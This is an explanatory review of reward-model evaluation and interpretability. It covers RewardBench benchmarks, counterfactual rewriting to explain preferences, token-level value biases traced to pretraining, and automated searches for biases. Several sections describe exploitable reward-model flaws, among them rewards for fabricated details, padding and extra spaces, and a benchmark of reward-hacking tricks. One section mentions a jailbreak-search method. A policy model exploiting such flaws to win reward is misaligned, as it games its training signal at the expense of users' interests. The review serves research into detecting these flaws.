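Developers often train several reward models and keep the one that scores best on a benchmark. The benchmark then becomes part of the objective, even though it never appears in the loss. *RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It pairs a better and a worse answer to each prompt, covering chat, reasoning and safety, and measures how often a reward model scores the better answer higher. Others followed. According to Wu, RMB covers 49 real-world scenarios, and RM-Bench tests whether reward models can detect subtle changes in content without being biased by style.

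Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out to make the test harder and broader. Each prompt in most of the benchmark has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing yields 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, whereas most earlier benchmarks recycled prompts from tests of language models. The 1,865 prompts fall into six groups:

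- **Factuality:** spotting made-up or mistaken claims.
- **Precise instruction following:** checking constraints such as "answer without the letter u".
- **Math:** finding the one correct solution.
- **Safety:** preferring a refusal where the model ought to refuse.
- **Focus:** preferring an answer that stays on topic.
- **Ties:** handling questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow".

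The Ties group tests the gaps between scores as well as their order. A reward model should score right answers such as "red" and "green" above any wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers. Otherwise, training might push the policy more strongly toward saying "red" than toward answering correctly.

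Reward models scored about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one. Scores on the two benchmarks were also less correlated for other developers' models than for the models Malik and colleagues trained. They take the weaker correlation as a possible sign that developers had been tuning their models to the old benchmark, as one would expect if that benchmark had become part of the objective.

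The average also doesn't show how much a model's scores vary between categories. Skywork-Reward-V2, with 8 billion parameters, had the highest average of the models that Malik and colleagues tested, at 84.1%, but it scored 98.4% on Focus and only 66.3% on precise instructions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model acting as a judge, averaged 79.5% but scored 89.8% on Math, 12 points more than Skywork. A developer who used the average to choose between them for training a maths tutor would have picked the model that scored lower on Math.

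Researchers still use the benchmark. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) compared judges on it, leaving out Ties because it didn't fit the paper's pick-the-best format. But a high score doesn't guarantee that a reward model will train a good policy. Malik and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

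A benchmark can also be narrow because a model can get the right answers for the wrong reasons, and you can't tell this from its scores. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for surface cues that give the answer away. They had a language model propose patterns as short programs, such as one that checks whether an answer exceeds 300 words. They kept the patterns that predicted which answers were right or wrong in one part of the benchmark and again in a held-out part.

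In Focus, the odds that an answer was wrong were 6.4 times as high for answers over 300 words as for shorter ones. Three out of four answers are wrong overall, and knowing that an answer exceeds 300 words raises the probability that it is wrong only from 75% to 82%. The usual concern is that reward models score long answers too highly, but a model with that bias would lose points on Focus. A model that scored long answers lower could gain some points even if it didn't assess whether they were on topic.

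The cues in Math and Safety are much stronger. Math answers containing the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" were correct 86% of the time, compared with 25% for answers in general. Perhaps one of the better models at maths tends to open that way. In Safety, 89% of the answers with apologetic language were correct. But this cue isn't clearly spurious, because the right answer to a Safety prompt is a refusal, and refusals often include an apology. Ravuru and Srivastava make a similar point about film reviews, where words like "excellent" predict a positive rating because they express it.

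None of the 95 patterns tested for precise instructions was confirmed. This group may have no surface cues, or the programs may have been unable to express them.

Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test any reward models on these cues, so their results show that a model could exploit them, but not whether any model does. When they studied a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, they found a word pattern that raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold, but no evidence that either of the two networks they tested relied on it, though they had only 27 examples to test it with.

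### What more data would cure

Missing criteria are the easiest fault to fix with more data, as long as the new pairs differ in the qualities the old ones left out. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two collections of preferences. One was better for Focus and Safety, the other for Factuality. For every base model they tried, training on both worked better on average than training on either alone. But mixing collections can add hidden context. A model trained on both HH-RLHF and LMArena would learn from people who liked refusals of harmful requests and people who voted against refusals, without any information about which group a label came from.

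More data can partly make up for the lack of reasons in the labels, but only if the new pairs separate qualities that went together in the old ones, such as correctness and length. Asking raters for their reasons, or for a separate verdict on each criterion, provides the missing information more directly.

Collecting more choices won't fix the problem of merging people who disagree. In the example with 60 and 40 raters, suppose the 40 would each lose only 0.1 units instead of 5. A would then be better by 0.56 units on average, but the raters would make the same choices, so a learner trained only on choices can't tell the two situations apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that any method that learns a single set of values from comparisons will get the order wrong in some cases, even with unlimited data.

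Developers could instead ask raters how much they value each answer, and ordinary least-squares regression would then recover the average value. They can also record who gave each label and adapt the reward function to each rater, rather than using one function for everyone. Movva and colleagues used a few examples from each Community Alignment rater to adjust the weights on selected features for that rater, which improved their predictions of the rater's other choices.

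Adding more questions to a benchmark makes its scores more precise, but if developers write the new questions in the same way, the same cues will reveal the answers. Developers also need questions in which the cue points to the wrong answer, such as maths problems where the solution containing the phrase "step by step" is the one with the mistake.

Correcting old labels sometimes improves a reward model more than collecting new ones. Movva and colleagues report that relabelling the LMArena examples in which users had voted for harmful answers over refusals improved safety on RewardBench 2 by 37%, with no loss in overall performance. But each prompt in the benchmark's Safety group has one refusal and three answers that comply, and the refusal is always right. A reward model would therefore do well whether it had learned to recognise dangerous requests or only to score refusals highly.

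## Explaining why a reward model prefers one answer to another

To test whether a reward model detects dangerous requests or just gives refusals high scores, a developer could replace a dangerous request with a harmless one and check whether the refusal still scores higher than a helpful answer. Most methods for explaining reward models use experiments like this, which change one thing and compare the scores before and after.

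### Three levels of interpretability

The narrowest aim is to explain the model's preference between two particular answers, whether or not the explanation holds for other pairs. The explanation names a property that differs between the two answers, such as whether the first sentence answers the question. It succeeds if changing that property, and as little else as possible, moves the scores in the direction the explanation implies.

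A general description says which features of an answer affect the reward model's scores across many prompts, for example that longer answers score higher on average. It is correct if changing only the length of a large sample of answers would have the claimed effect on their scores. The estimate shouldn't depend on whether the long answers in the sample also contain fewer typos.

The most demanding aim is to let a person predict the scores of new answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures success at this as a difference:

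$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without them}$$

The subtraction matters because people can often guess which answer a reward model prefers by picking the better one, so an explanation has to help them guess more accurately than they would without it.

A correct general description of a reward model can still give the wrong explanation of some comparisons. For example, length might raise scores on average but lower them for yes-or-no questions. And a thousand correct explanations of single comparisons may be too many, or too inconsistent, for anyone to use them to predict the next score.

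### One pair of answers, step by step

Counterfactual rewriting tests an explanation by editing the answers. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the prompt "Why can cattle fly?" and a small version of Skywork-Reward-V2. The model gave a score of 7.06 to an answer that begins "Cattle cannot fly" and then explains that they lack wings and the necessary muscles. The other answer, which scored 0.30, begins with the biological family of cattle and doesn't address flight until its third sentence, which also contains the false clause that cattle "have wings or the ability to fly".

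1. **Propose a reason.** The suggested explanation is that the model rewards answering the question directly before giving context.
2. **Add the behaviour to the losing answer.** A language model put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front and left the rest alone. The score rose from 0.30 to 3.03.
3. **Remove it from the winning answer.** The language model moved the conclusion behind the explanation. The score fell from 7.06 to 5.75.
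4. **Compare the changes with the original gap.** The gap was 6.77, so the addition closed about 40% of it and the removal about 19%.

Both scores moved in the expected direction, which supports the explanation. But neither edit came close to reversing the preference, so most of the gap must have other causes. The false clause about wings is an obvious candidate, and deleting it and scoring the answer again would test this.

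The addition changed the answer's content as well as the order of its sentences. It flatly denied that cattle have wings, which the answer had half-claimed, so the answer may have scored higher because it seemed more correct.

### Rewriting twice

Unintended changes are common because language models tend to tidy up whatever they rewrite. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this in *RATE* using a property that shouldn't affect a reward, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to some of the reviews that started with a vowel. One began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", and FsfairX, an open reward model, scored it at −7.6. They then asked GPT-4o to change only the opening. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and its version, which began "Great to see some of my favorite stars", scored −5.6.

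Anyone who compared these two scores would conclude that starting with a vowel costs 2.0 points. Reber and colleagues instead had GPT-4o rewrite the new version so that it started with a vowel again. The result, "It was great to see some of my favorite stars", also scored −5.6. If y is the original answer, y′ the rewrite without the property and y″ the second rewrite that restores it, the two estimates of the property's effect are:

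$$\text{one rewrite: } r(x,y) - r(x,y') = -7.6 - (-5.6) = -2.0$$

$$\text{two rewrites: } r(x,y'') - r(x,y') = -5.6 - (-5.6) = 0$$

The second estimate compares two tidied texts, so the effect of tidying cancels out. Reber and colleagues average this difference over many answers to get a general description. When they put typos in a growing share of the words in reviews that started with a vowel, the estimate from one rewrite became increasingly negative, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

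The average is provably correct under two assumptions. First, the side effects of rewriting must not depend on its direction, so GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it adds the property as when it removes it. Second, the effect of these side effects on the reward must not depend on the answer's other properties. If a reward model rewarded length only in well-formatted answers, for example, an estimate from tidied answers would be wrong for messy ones.

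The correction can be large for ordinary answers too. One answer about the history of shooting games, typed without capital letters, scored 0.117 with ArmoRM. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, an apparent gain of 0.038 from length. When GPT-4o shortened that version again, it still scored 0.147, which leaves only 0.007 for length. (This would understate the effect if the shortened version was still longer than the original.)

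Reber and colleagues found that length affects the scores of several reward models much less than a simple comparison of long and short answers indicates. They suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may largely come from such comparisons. NCSOFT tried to correct biases in FsfairX, including length bias, in its own reward model, but that model improved less by Reber and colleagues' measure than it seemed to.

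Rewriting an answer twice can't remove a side effect that always comes with the property being changed. When GPT-4o made one answer's sentiment negative, it changed a list of what a criminal justice degree is "able to" do into a list of what it is "unable to" do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the sentiment positive again. The two rewrites differ in what they claim as well as in sentiment, so we can't tell from their scores which difference the reward model responded to.

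Some properties also don't fit some texts. After two rewrites to change its sentiment, a neutral question about folding clothes became one about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues read samples to check for such cases, and they acknowledge that judging the quality of a rewrite is subjective.

### Explanations from a preset list

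RATE describes average effects. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) instead ask which changes would reverse the reward model's preference between two particular answers. They use a list of 15 attributes, including correctness, harmlessness, clarity and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in both answers. It then rewrites the preferred answer to make it worse in that respect, or the other answer to make it better, keeping its edits close to those words.

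Jiang and colleagues call a rewrite a counterfactual if it reverses the reward model's preference and a semifactual if it leaves the preference unchanged. Both edits to the cattle answers were semifactuals.

This method could reverse the preference by editing either answer, for at least one of the 15 attributes, in 80% of comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 69% from its harmlessness data. Random rewrites by GPT-4o did so in 21% and 22%. On HelpSteer2, where answers run to about 800 words, the method succeeded in only 33% of comparisons, perhaps because small edits matter less in long texts.

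To describe a reward model's preferences in general terms, Jiang and colleagues count how often changing each attribute of an answer reverses a preference. They compared three small open reward models, only one of which was trained on harmlessness data. That model's preferences on the harmlessness comparisons were the most distinctive, and they flipped most often when a rewrite made the winning answer more harmful, less sensitive or less neutral, or made it answer a question it had avoided. This is good evidence for the method because the researchers knew from the training data what result to expect.

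Explanations can also reveal differences between models that make the same choice, which the original scores don't show. In one comparison, two models both preferred an answer that withheld the identity of a phone number's owner to one that tried to find it out. For the model without harmlessness training, rewriting the first answer to be less appropriate or less assertive reversed the preference. For the model with that training, only rewrites that changed the answer's sensitivity or informativeness did so. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model's preference has a more trustworthy basis.

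But counting reversals can miss a property that moves every score by a moderate amount, because whether a preference flips depends on how far apart the scores were to begin with. Jiang and colleagues also use only one rewrite, which doesn't solve the tidying problem. And a preset list can't reveal a preference for anything not on it.

### When a change in reward doesn't matter

Even when an effect on the score is measured correctly, it may have little influence on the policy. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) found this in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, using saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of an image influences a network's output. They studied simple games instead of language, and believed they were the first to apply neural-network interpretability methods to reward functions.

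Michaud and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward in a game where an agent moves around a grid and receives 1 for reaching a goal square. Saliency maps showed that the network depended almost entirely on the image after each move, although computing the true reward also requires the image before the move, to locate the goal. They guessed that the network had instead learned to output 1 when no goal is visible and 0 otherwise, since an agent standing on the goal hides it.

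They tested this guess with images they made by hand. When they removed the goal, the network output about 1, as if the agent had reached it. When they showed two goals and put the agent on one of them, the network output about 0. So the saliency maps had helped them discover that the network had learned the wrong rule.

But a policy trained on this faulty reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even in a version of the game with two goals. The second goal had shifted the rewards for reaching a goal and for not reaching it, but reaching it still earned a higher reward. Saliency methods treat all changes in output as equally important, yet doubling every reward in such games doesn't affect a policy, while a tiny change that swaps the best and second-best outcomes can alter its behaviour completely. Michaud and colleagues concluded that these methods flag major faults along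 with many irrelevant changes.

Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes any shift that their scores share, but it doesn't show whether the policy will ever write answers that differ in the property being tested. Reber and colleagues say RATE has the same limit, because it measures a reward model's sensitivity and it remains unclear how that sensitivity carries over to a language model trained on the reward.

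### Training a model to write the explanations

He and colleagues wanted explanations that weren't limited to a preset list. Given a prompt, two answers and which answer scored higher, their language model, RewardExplainer, proposes short descriptions of behaviours that may explain the preference. Each description has to name one behaviour that an editor could add or remove, such as "restates the original equation before solving it".

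They trained the explainer in two stages. It first learned to imitate GPT-4o's explanations for 4,825 pairs. Then it proposed several explanations for each of 4,000 further pairs, and each explanation was tested as in the cattle example. Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, added the behaviour to the losing answer and removed it from the winning one, and the reward model scored both edited answers. An explanation passed if the losing answer's score rose and the winning answer's score fell. He and colleagues then used DPO to train the explainer to prefer the explanations that passed to an equal number that failed.

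They then tested three explanations for each of 300 new pairs, with GPT-5-mini as the rewriter. The results for FsfairX were:

| Source of the explanations | Passed when added | Passed when removed | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| RewardExplainer, after imitation only | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| RewardExplainer, after both stages | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

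The explainer in the last two rows is Qwen3-4B, a model with only 4 billion parameters. After training by imitation, it was slightly worse than its teacher, so the improvement came from training on test results. For the two other reward models in the study, the best explainers passed both tests 41% and 45% of the time, respectively, about 6 and 7 percentage points more than GPT-4o.

The comparison with contrastive explanations is somewhat unfair to Jiang and colleagues. In this baseline, GPT-4o picked three of the 15 attributes for each pair before any testing, whereas the method Jiang and colleagues proposed tries all 15 and reports which ones changed the preference. The 21% therefore mostly measures how well GPT-4o guesses which attributes matter.

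Editing an answer and scoring it again can show why a reward model preferred it. In one example, a reward model scored two wrong answers to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. The answer that worked through the steps and arrived at v = 24 scored 4.81, while the one that just stated v = 4 scored 2.39. Removing the steps from the first answer cut its score by 3.59, enough to reverse the preference, so the model was rewarding visible working even though the working was wrong.

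He and colleagues also grouped explanations from 100 pairs into 15 general tendencies of one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. To look for biases, they took pairs where the model disagreed with people and used the explanations that had passed both tests. They then rewrote rejected answers to contain the suspect behaviours, such as padding, and trained the model further on these pairs mixed with ordinary preference data. Its score on a benchmark of reward-hacking tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary data alone raised it to 76.2%, so the explanations account for only 2.5 of the 8.5 points.

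### What the failures mean

Even the best explainer failed at least one of the two tests more than half the time. The tests are lenient, since any score change in the right direction counts, however small. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of explanations would still pass both tests.

An explanation can be true and still fail the test. The rewriter may have edited the answer badly, or found no small edit that would work. The behaviour may also matter only when combined with something else. For example, a reward model might score a correct solution higher for having a numbered list of steps, but not a hopeless one, in which case adding the list to the losing answer wouldn't raise its score. But a user who reads one of these explanations without testing it can't tell whether it is among the 48% that would pass.

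A pass doesn't prove that an explanation is true either, because the rewriter can change more than the behaviour being tested. He and colleagues compare each rewrite with the original, without RATE's second rewrite. Testing both adding and removing the behaviour gives some protection. If the rewriter always improves the text a little, the explanation is more likely to pass when the behaviour is added but less likely to pass when it is removed.

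That protection fails if the side effects differ between the two edits. One explanation was that the reward model gave higher scores to answers that asked the user what type of wave a question was about. The rewriter added this behaviour to the losing answer by replacing an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon, and the score rose by 2.47. The rewriter removed it from the winning answer by deleting the last sentence, and the score fell by only 0.31. Much of the rise may have come from removing the question about the moon.

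He and colleagues told the rewriter not to correct mistakes or make general improvements, and had two language models grade its edits to 50 pairs. The average grades were above 9 out of 10. But one of the graders was GPT-5-mini, which had also written the edits, and the other came from the same company. A grader may also overlook a small change in wording that affects the reward. People could edit a sample of the answers by hand to see whether the pass rates stay about the same.

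Because the explainer is trained on test results, it learns to propose whatever passes, and a behaviour is more likely to pass if a language model can easily edit it in and out. Part of the improvement from 32% to 48% may therefore reflect explanations that are easier to test rather than more accurate. He and colleagues reduced this risk by using different rewriters for training and evaluation, though both were OpenAI models.

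### Can anyone predict the next score?

He and colleagues gave a language-model judge two answers and one explanation, and asked it to choose the answer that fitted the explanation better. With explanations from the best explainer, the judge chose the higher-scoring answer 92% of the time, compared with 75% with GPT-4o's. This did not test whether the explanations could predict the reward model's preference, because the explainer was given both answers and told which had won before it wrote each explanation. It could do well by describing any visible difference between the answers, even one the reward model ignored. At least 43% of its explanations led the judge to the right answer but failed one of the editing tests.

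Predicting new scores is harder. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) requires explanations used for prediction to be general enough to apply to new inputs and precise enough to yield correct predictions. The 15 tendencies of RM-Mistral-7B are general but not very precise. One is a preference for plain answers without digressions, and another is a preference for answers that add background beyond the question. Both may be real, but someone who knows only the list can't tell which will matter more for a new pair of answers.

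*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output. Participants could edit texts, watch the model's predictions change and read explanations of them. When asked to predict the output for new texts, they did only slightly better than chance, and the explanations didn't help. This was true even for linear models, which add up a weight for each word and which researchers often consider interpretable by design. The study didn't test reward models, but modern ones are far more complicated than the models it used.

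Researchers often replace the people in such tests with language models, which cost less. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that these models mostly make little use of the explanations. The study had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that identifies a person's profession from a biography. On several datasets, the language models were right more than 70% of the time when given only the names of the categories, and adding explanations helped little. One method explained the category "dentist" with words about dentistry and another with words about professors, but the language models were equally accurate on that group of professions with either method.

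The likely reason is that the language models were solving the task themselves and using their own answers as predictions of the classifier's. Poché and colleagues recommend including more cases where the classifier is wrong. For a reward model, that would mean including more pairs where its choice differs from people's, because a judge can predict its choice on the other pairs just by picking the better answer.

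## Preferences found in reward models that nobody specified

Researchers who test only the preferences they already suspect will miss many pairs where a reward model's choice differs from people's. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided guessing by having ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer to one question, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

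### Every token as an answer

Exhaustive token search runs a reward model on every possible one-token answer and sorts the answers by score. Models built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000 tokens and those built on Meta's Llama 3 about 128,000, including parts of words, emoji and fragments of code. Searching all two-token answers is impractical, since 128,000 tokens make more than 16 billion pairs. Nine of the ten reward models tested ranked in the top twenty on RewardBench, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters.

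Two of the models, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama, came from the same developer. The Gemma-based model gave its highest score, 4.56, to "LOVE". It scored "sonder" not far below, a word John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The Llama-based model put "freedom" first, with "imagination" and "opportunity" also near the top. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model mostly to bits of code such as ".assertFalse". Christian and colleagues saw traces of harmlessness training in the first list and of helpfulness training in the second. But according to their later work, the developer used the same preference data for both models, so the data alone can't explain the difference.

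To compare the models with people, they turned to EloEverything, a website where visitors see two Wikipedia topics and choose which they rank higher. It had collected 1.8 million choices about more than 7,000 topics. The reward models scored the same topics as answers to a similar question. Five of them put "Unconditional love" first, one chose "Sports bra", and ArmoRM chose the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. On average, two reward models put a pair of topics in the same order about 78% of the time, and a reward model agreed with the website's ranking about 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%. (These percentages come from Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, which averaged 0.55 and 0.29.)

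The website's visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. This comparison is imperfect because the visitors saw pictures, don't represent any population, and were ranking things "higher", which isn't the same as calling them the greatest. The disagreement among the models is harder to dismiss, because all ten were given the same question and had done well on the same benchmark. A developer who swaps one of them for another may change what she rewards without noticing.

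### Framing, frequency and names of groups

Christian and colleagues repeated the token search with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". For the two positive questions, scores varied more with how positive a word was than with how negative it was in eight or nine of the ten models. For "worst", the pattern reversed on average, but only five models showed the reversal. People behave similarly when choosing between two holidays. They attend to the attractions when asked which to take and to the drawbacks when asked which to cancel.

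Christian and colleagues worry that reward models may distinguish poorly among bad answers because labellers usually say which answer is better and never which is worse. But a sensible judge might also give "murder" and "measles" similar scores as candidates for the greatest thing ever, because both are useless answers. The EloEverything rankings support the worry a little, since models agreed with people less about the order of the bottom 100 topics (τ of 0.08) than the top 100 (τ of 0.19), though neither figure is high.

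Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, significantly so in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could explain this. After Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". They suspect that it comes from the underlying language model, which was originally trained to predict likely words. Alternatively, familiar words may be better answers than obscure ones, and labellers would agree.

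The most troubling result is that reward models gave some words for groups of people very low scores. "Homosexuals" had the second-lowest score of any token in the Llama-based model described above, and "blacks" scored near the bottom in the related Gemma-based model. Among the EloEverything topics, the website's visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average.

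The models seem to penalise the words for these groups whatever the question, which need not mean that they have learned contempt for the groups themselves. "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest thing" and "worst thing" questions, although a low score is appropriate for the "worst thing" question. Christian and colleagues' explanation is that such words turn up disproportionately in the unsafe answers that labellers reject, so a model learns to mark down any mention of them. Hate speech detectors have made the same mistake with words like "Muslim" and "mosque". A policy trained on such a reward might avoid mentioning these groups even in a history lesson.

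### Same labels, different base model

The model that favoured love and the one that favoured freedom had the same developer and preference data but different base models, the language models from which training started. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the base model explains such differences.

The researchers used a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". Many entries are stems, such as "achiev-", which they completed by hand to get 963 words. The main comparison used the nouns. They also varied the question, combining three adjectives ("best", "greatest", "most good"), three scopes ("ever", "in the world",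 "of all time") and three ways of requesting one word to make 27 positive prompts. They built 27 negative prompts the same way.

Across the ten reward models from the earlier study, the six built on Llama ranked agency words higher than the four built on Gemma did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences reversed for the negative prompts, so the Llama-based models don't score agency words higher whatever the question. The names of groups, however, do seem to get lower scores whatever the question.

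The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If both sets of ranks were normally distributed with equal spread, a random draw from the higher set would beat one from the lower set about 61% of the time. The Llama-based models favored agency only relative to the Gemma-based models, and love still ranked near the top in both families. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

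A second dictionary gave messier results. For positive prompts, Llama-based models favoured words of authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models favoured care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the difference in care reversed for negative prompts. The differences in authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so those scores may well reflect the words themselves rather than how well they answer the prompt.

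### Tracing the difference to pretraining

If the base model is responsible, the difference should exist before anyone trains a reward model. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to the dictionary's nouns as answers to their prompts. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, with the same reversal for negative prompts. Both the instruction-tuned versions and the pretrained versions, which had been trained only on the initial bulk of text, showed this pattern.

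They then looked for the largest differences between the two language models without using any dictionary. As in DPO, they treated the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities as a reward. The raw ratio is dominated by junk, because one model may find a meaningless token ten thousand times likelier than the other does although neither would ever write it. So they weighted the ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

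$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p_{\text{Llama}}(y) + p_{\text{Gemma}}(y)}{2} \times \ln \frac{p_{\text{Llama}}(y)}{p_{\text{Gemma}}(y)}$$

Suppose Llama writes a word 50% of the time and Gemma writes it 10% of the time. The word's score is the average probability, 0.3, times the log-ratio, ln 5, or about 0.48. A junk token with probabilities of one in a million and one in ten billion has a much larger log-ratio, 9.2, but its score is only about 0.000005.

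Of 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score (0.50) for the "greatest thing" prompt. "Love" had the second lowest (−0.39), above only the marker for bold type. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma 2 models from 2 to 27 billion, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

### Does more preference data remove it?

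Existing reward models differ in too many ways to settle this, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings. They trained one pair on Skywork's collection of about 77,000 preferences, and other pairs on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 preferences from a separate collection. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search on it.

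On the Skywork data, the gap between the two models narrowed for the first third of training, as each moved toward the other, and then stopped narrowing. The Gemma-based model came to rate "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, and the Llama-based model came to rate "families" higher and "accuracy" lower. Training on more preference pairs left a smaller gap at the end, but which dataset the pairs came from made little difference. Christian and colleagues estimate that it takes about 100,000 pairs or more to remove most of the difference between Llama and Gemma.

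The preference was harder to train away in reward models built on Qwen, a third base model, from Alibaba. Those built on its 3-billion-parameter version favoured communion even more than Gemma-based ones, and the gap with Llama-based ones persisted after training on 106,000 pairs. The gap between Llama and Gemma was also large in two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. However, that team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and it may preserve the base model's values too.

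Christian and colleagues conclude that preference training can't easily overcome the preferences a model gets from pretraining. Their Qwen results fit this conclusion better than their comparison of Llama with Gemma, where more data did help. They trained with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns small additions to them. Training all the weights might erase more of the base model's preferences, but the study didn't compare the two methods.

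Presumably few labellers compared "freedom" with "love" as the greatest thing in the world, so the preference data don't determine which should rank higher. If the network initially gives "freedom" a higher probability, it will probably also score it higher after training.

### From single words to whole answers

The conclusion that a Llama-based reward model would make a chatbot value independence over family depends on two assumptions. The first is that the reward model's scores for single words carry over to whole answers, even though developers don't train chatbots to answer in one word. The second is that training passes those preferences on to the chatbot.

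Christian and colleagues (2025) searched for longer answers with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that other researchers had invented for finding jailbreaks. It starts from filler such as "x x x", uses the network's gradients to identify promising token replacements, and repeatedly makes swaps that raise the score. (It can also search for the lowest score.) For the Gemma-based model that had ranked "LOVE" first, the search for three-token answers found "LOVE" between two pairs of asterisks, which scored 9.05. The word alone had scored 4.56, so adding the asterisks, which mark bold type, roughly doubled the score. A longer search ended in praise of "authentic Love" followed by "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", which scored 9.68.

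The theme of love persisted, and the later study presents this as preliminary evidence that findings about single tokens generalise. The evidence is weak because the search finds the most extreme answers rather than typical ones, and a policy that stays close to ordinary English may never produce them. Christian and colleagues also didn't formally test the framing effect on longer answers, or compare those answers with human preferences. The topics from EloEverything extend the evidence slightly beyond single tokens, but they average only two words.

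A better test would compare two full answers to a question such as whether to take a job abroad or stay near one's parents. One answer would give more weight to independence and the other to family, with everything else as similar as possible. If reward models trained on the same labels but built on different base models disagreed about such pairs, the inference from single words would look much stronger. Testing whether the difference reaches the resulting language models would still require training policies on those rewards. Christian and colleagues suggest that it does, but they infer this from the highest-scoring tokens. If they are right, a Llama policy trained with a Llama-based reward model would get the preference for "Freedom" twice, once from the reward model and once from the penalty that keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the original Llama model.

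### Letting a language model look for biases

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a language model to look for suspicious patterns, because there are too many possible whole answers to score them all. It defines a bias as a property that raises the reward on average, even though a strong language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version of an answer without the property more often than the version with it.

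The search begins with answers to prompts on one topic. A language model reads the answers with their rewards and proposes properties that high-scoring answers share. Its prompt doesn't mention that the aim is to find biases. Another model rewrites answers to add or remove each property. The researchers keep the properties that the reward model favors most and the judge favors least, ask for variations on them and test again. The final candidates must pass with three rewriting models from different companies, so that one model's habits can't produce the result.

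Wang and colleagues applied this to Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, which then led RewardBench 2. Across 20 topics they found 17 candidates, 10 of which passed a final test on new prompts for both the reward model and the judge. The strangest grew out of a typo in one sampled answer about politics:

| Property | Average change in reward | Share of comparisons the judge decided in its favour |
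|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling mistakes | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two properties were unsuccessful candidates because the reward model penalized them too, but they led the search to spacing, which few people would have thought to test. The preference for triple spaces appeared for most conversational topics, but not all.

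The search also turned up a more serious candidate on questions about made-up events, in which the answer quotes a named official as evidence. Wang and colleagues then wrote their own broader description, covering any plausible but false details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a gap of that size implies that labellers would choose the fabricated version 93% of the time, but the judge chose it 16% of the time.

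He and colleagues also searched for biases, using explanations of 50 pairs from RM-Mistral-7B. They identified six suspected biases, including padding, needlessly polished wording, and precise-looking confidence ranges that make an answer seem better calibrated. Calling these biases requires a judgement about quality, since a confidence range improves an answer when the evidence supports it and is a fault only when it is made up.

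### Checking against people

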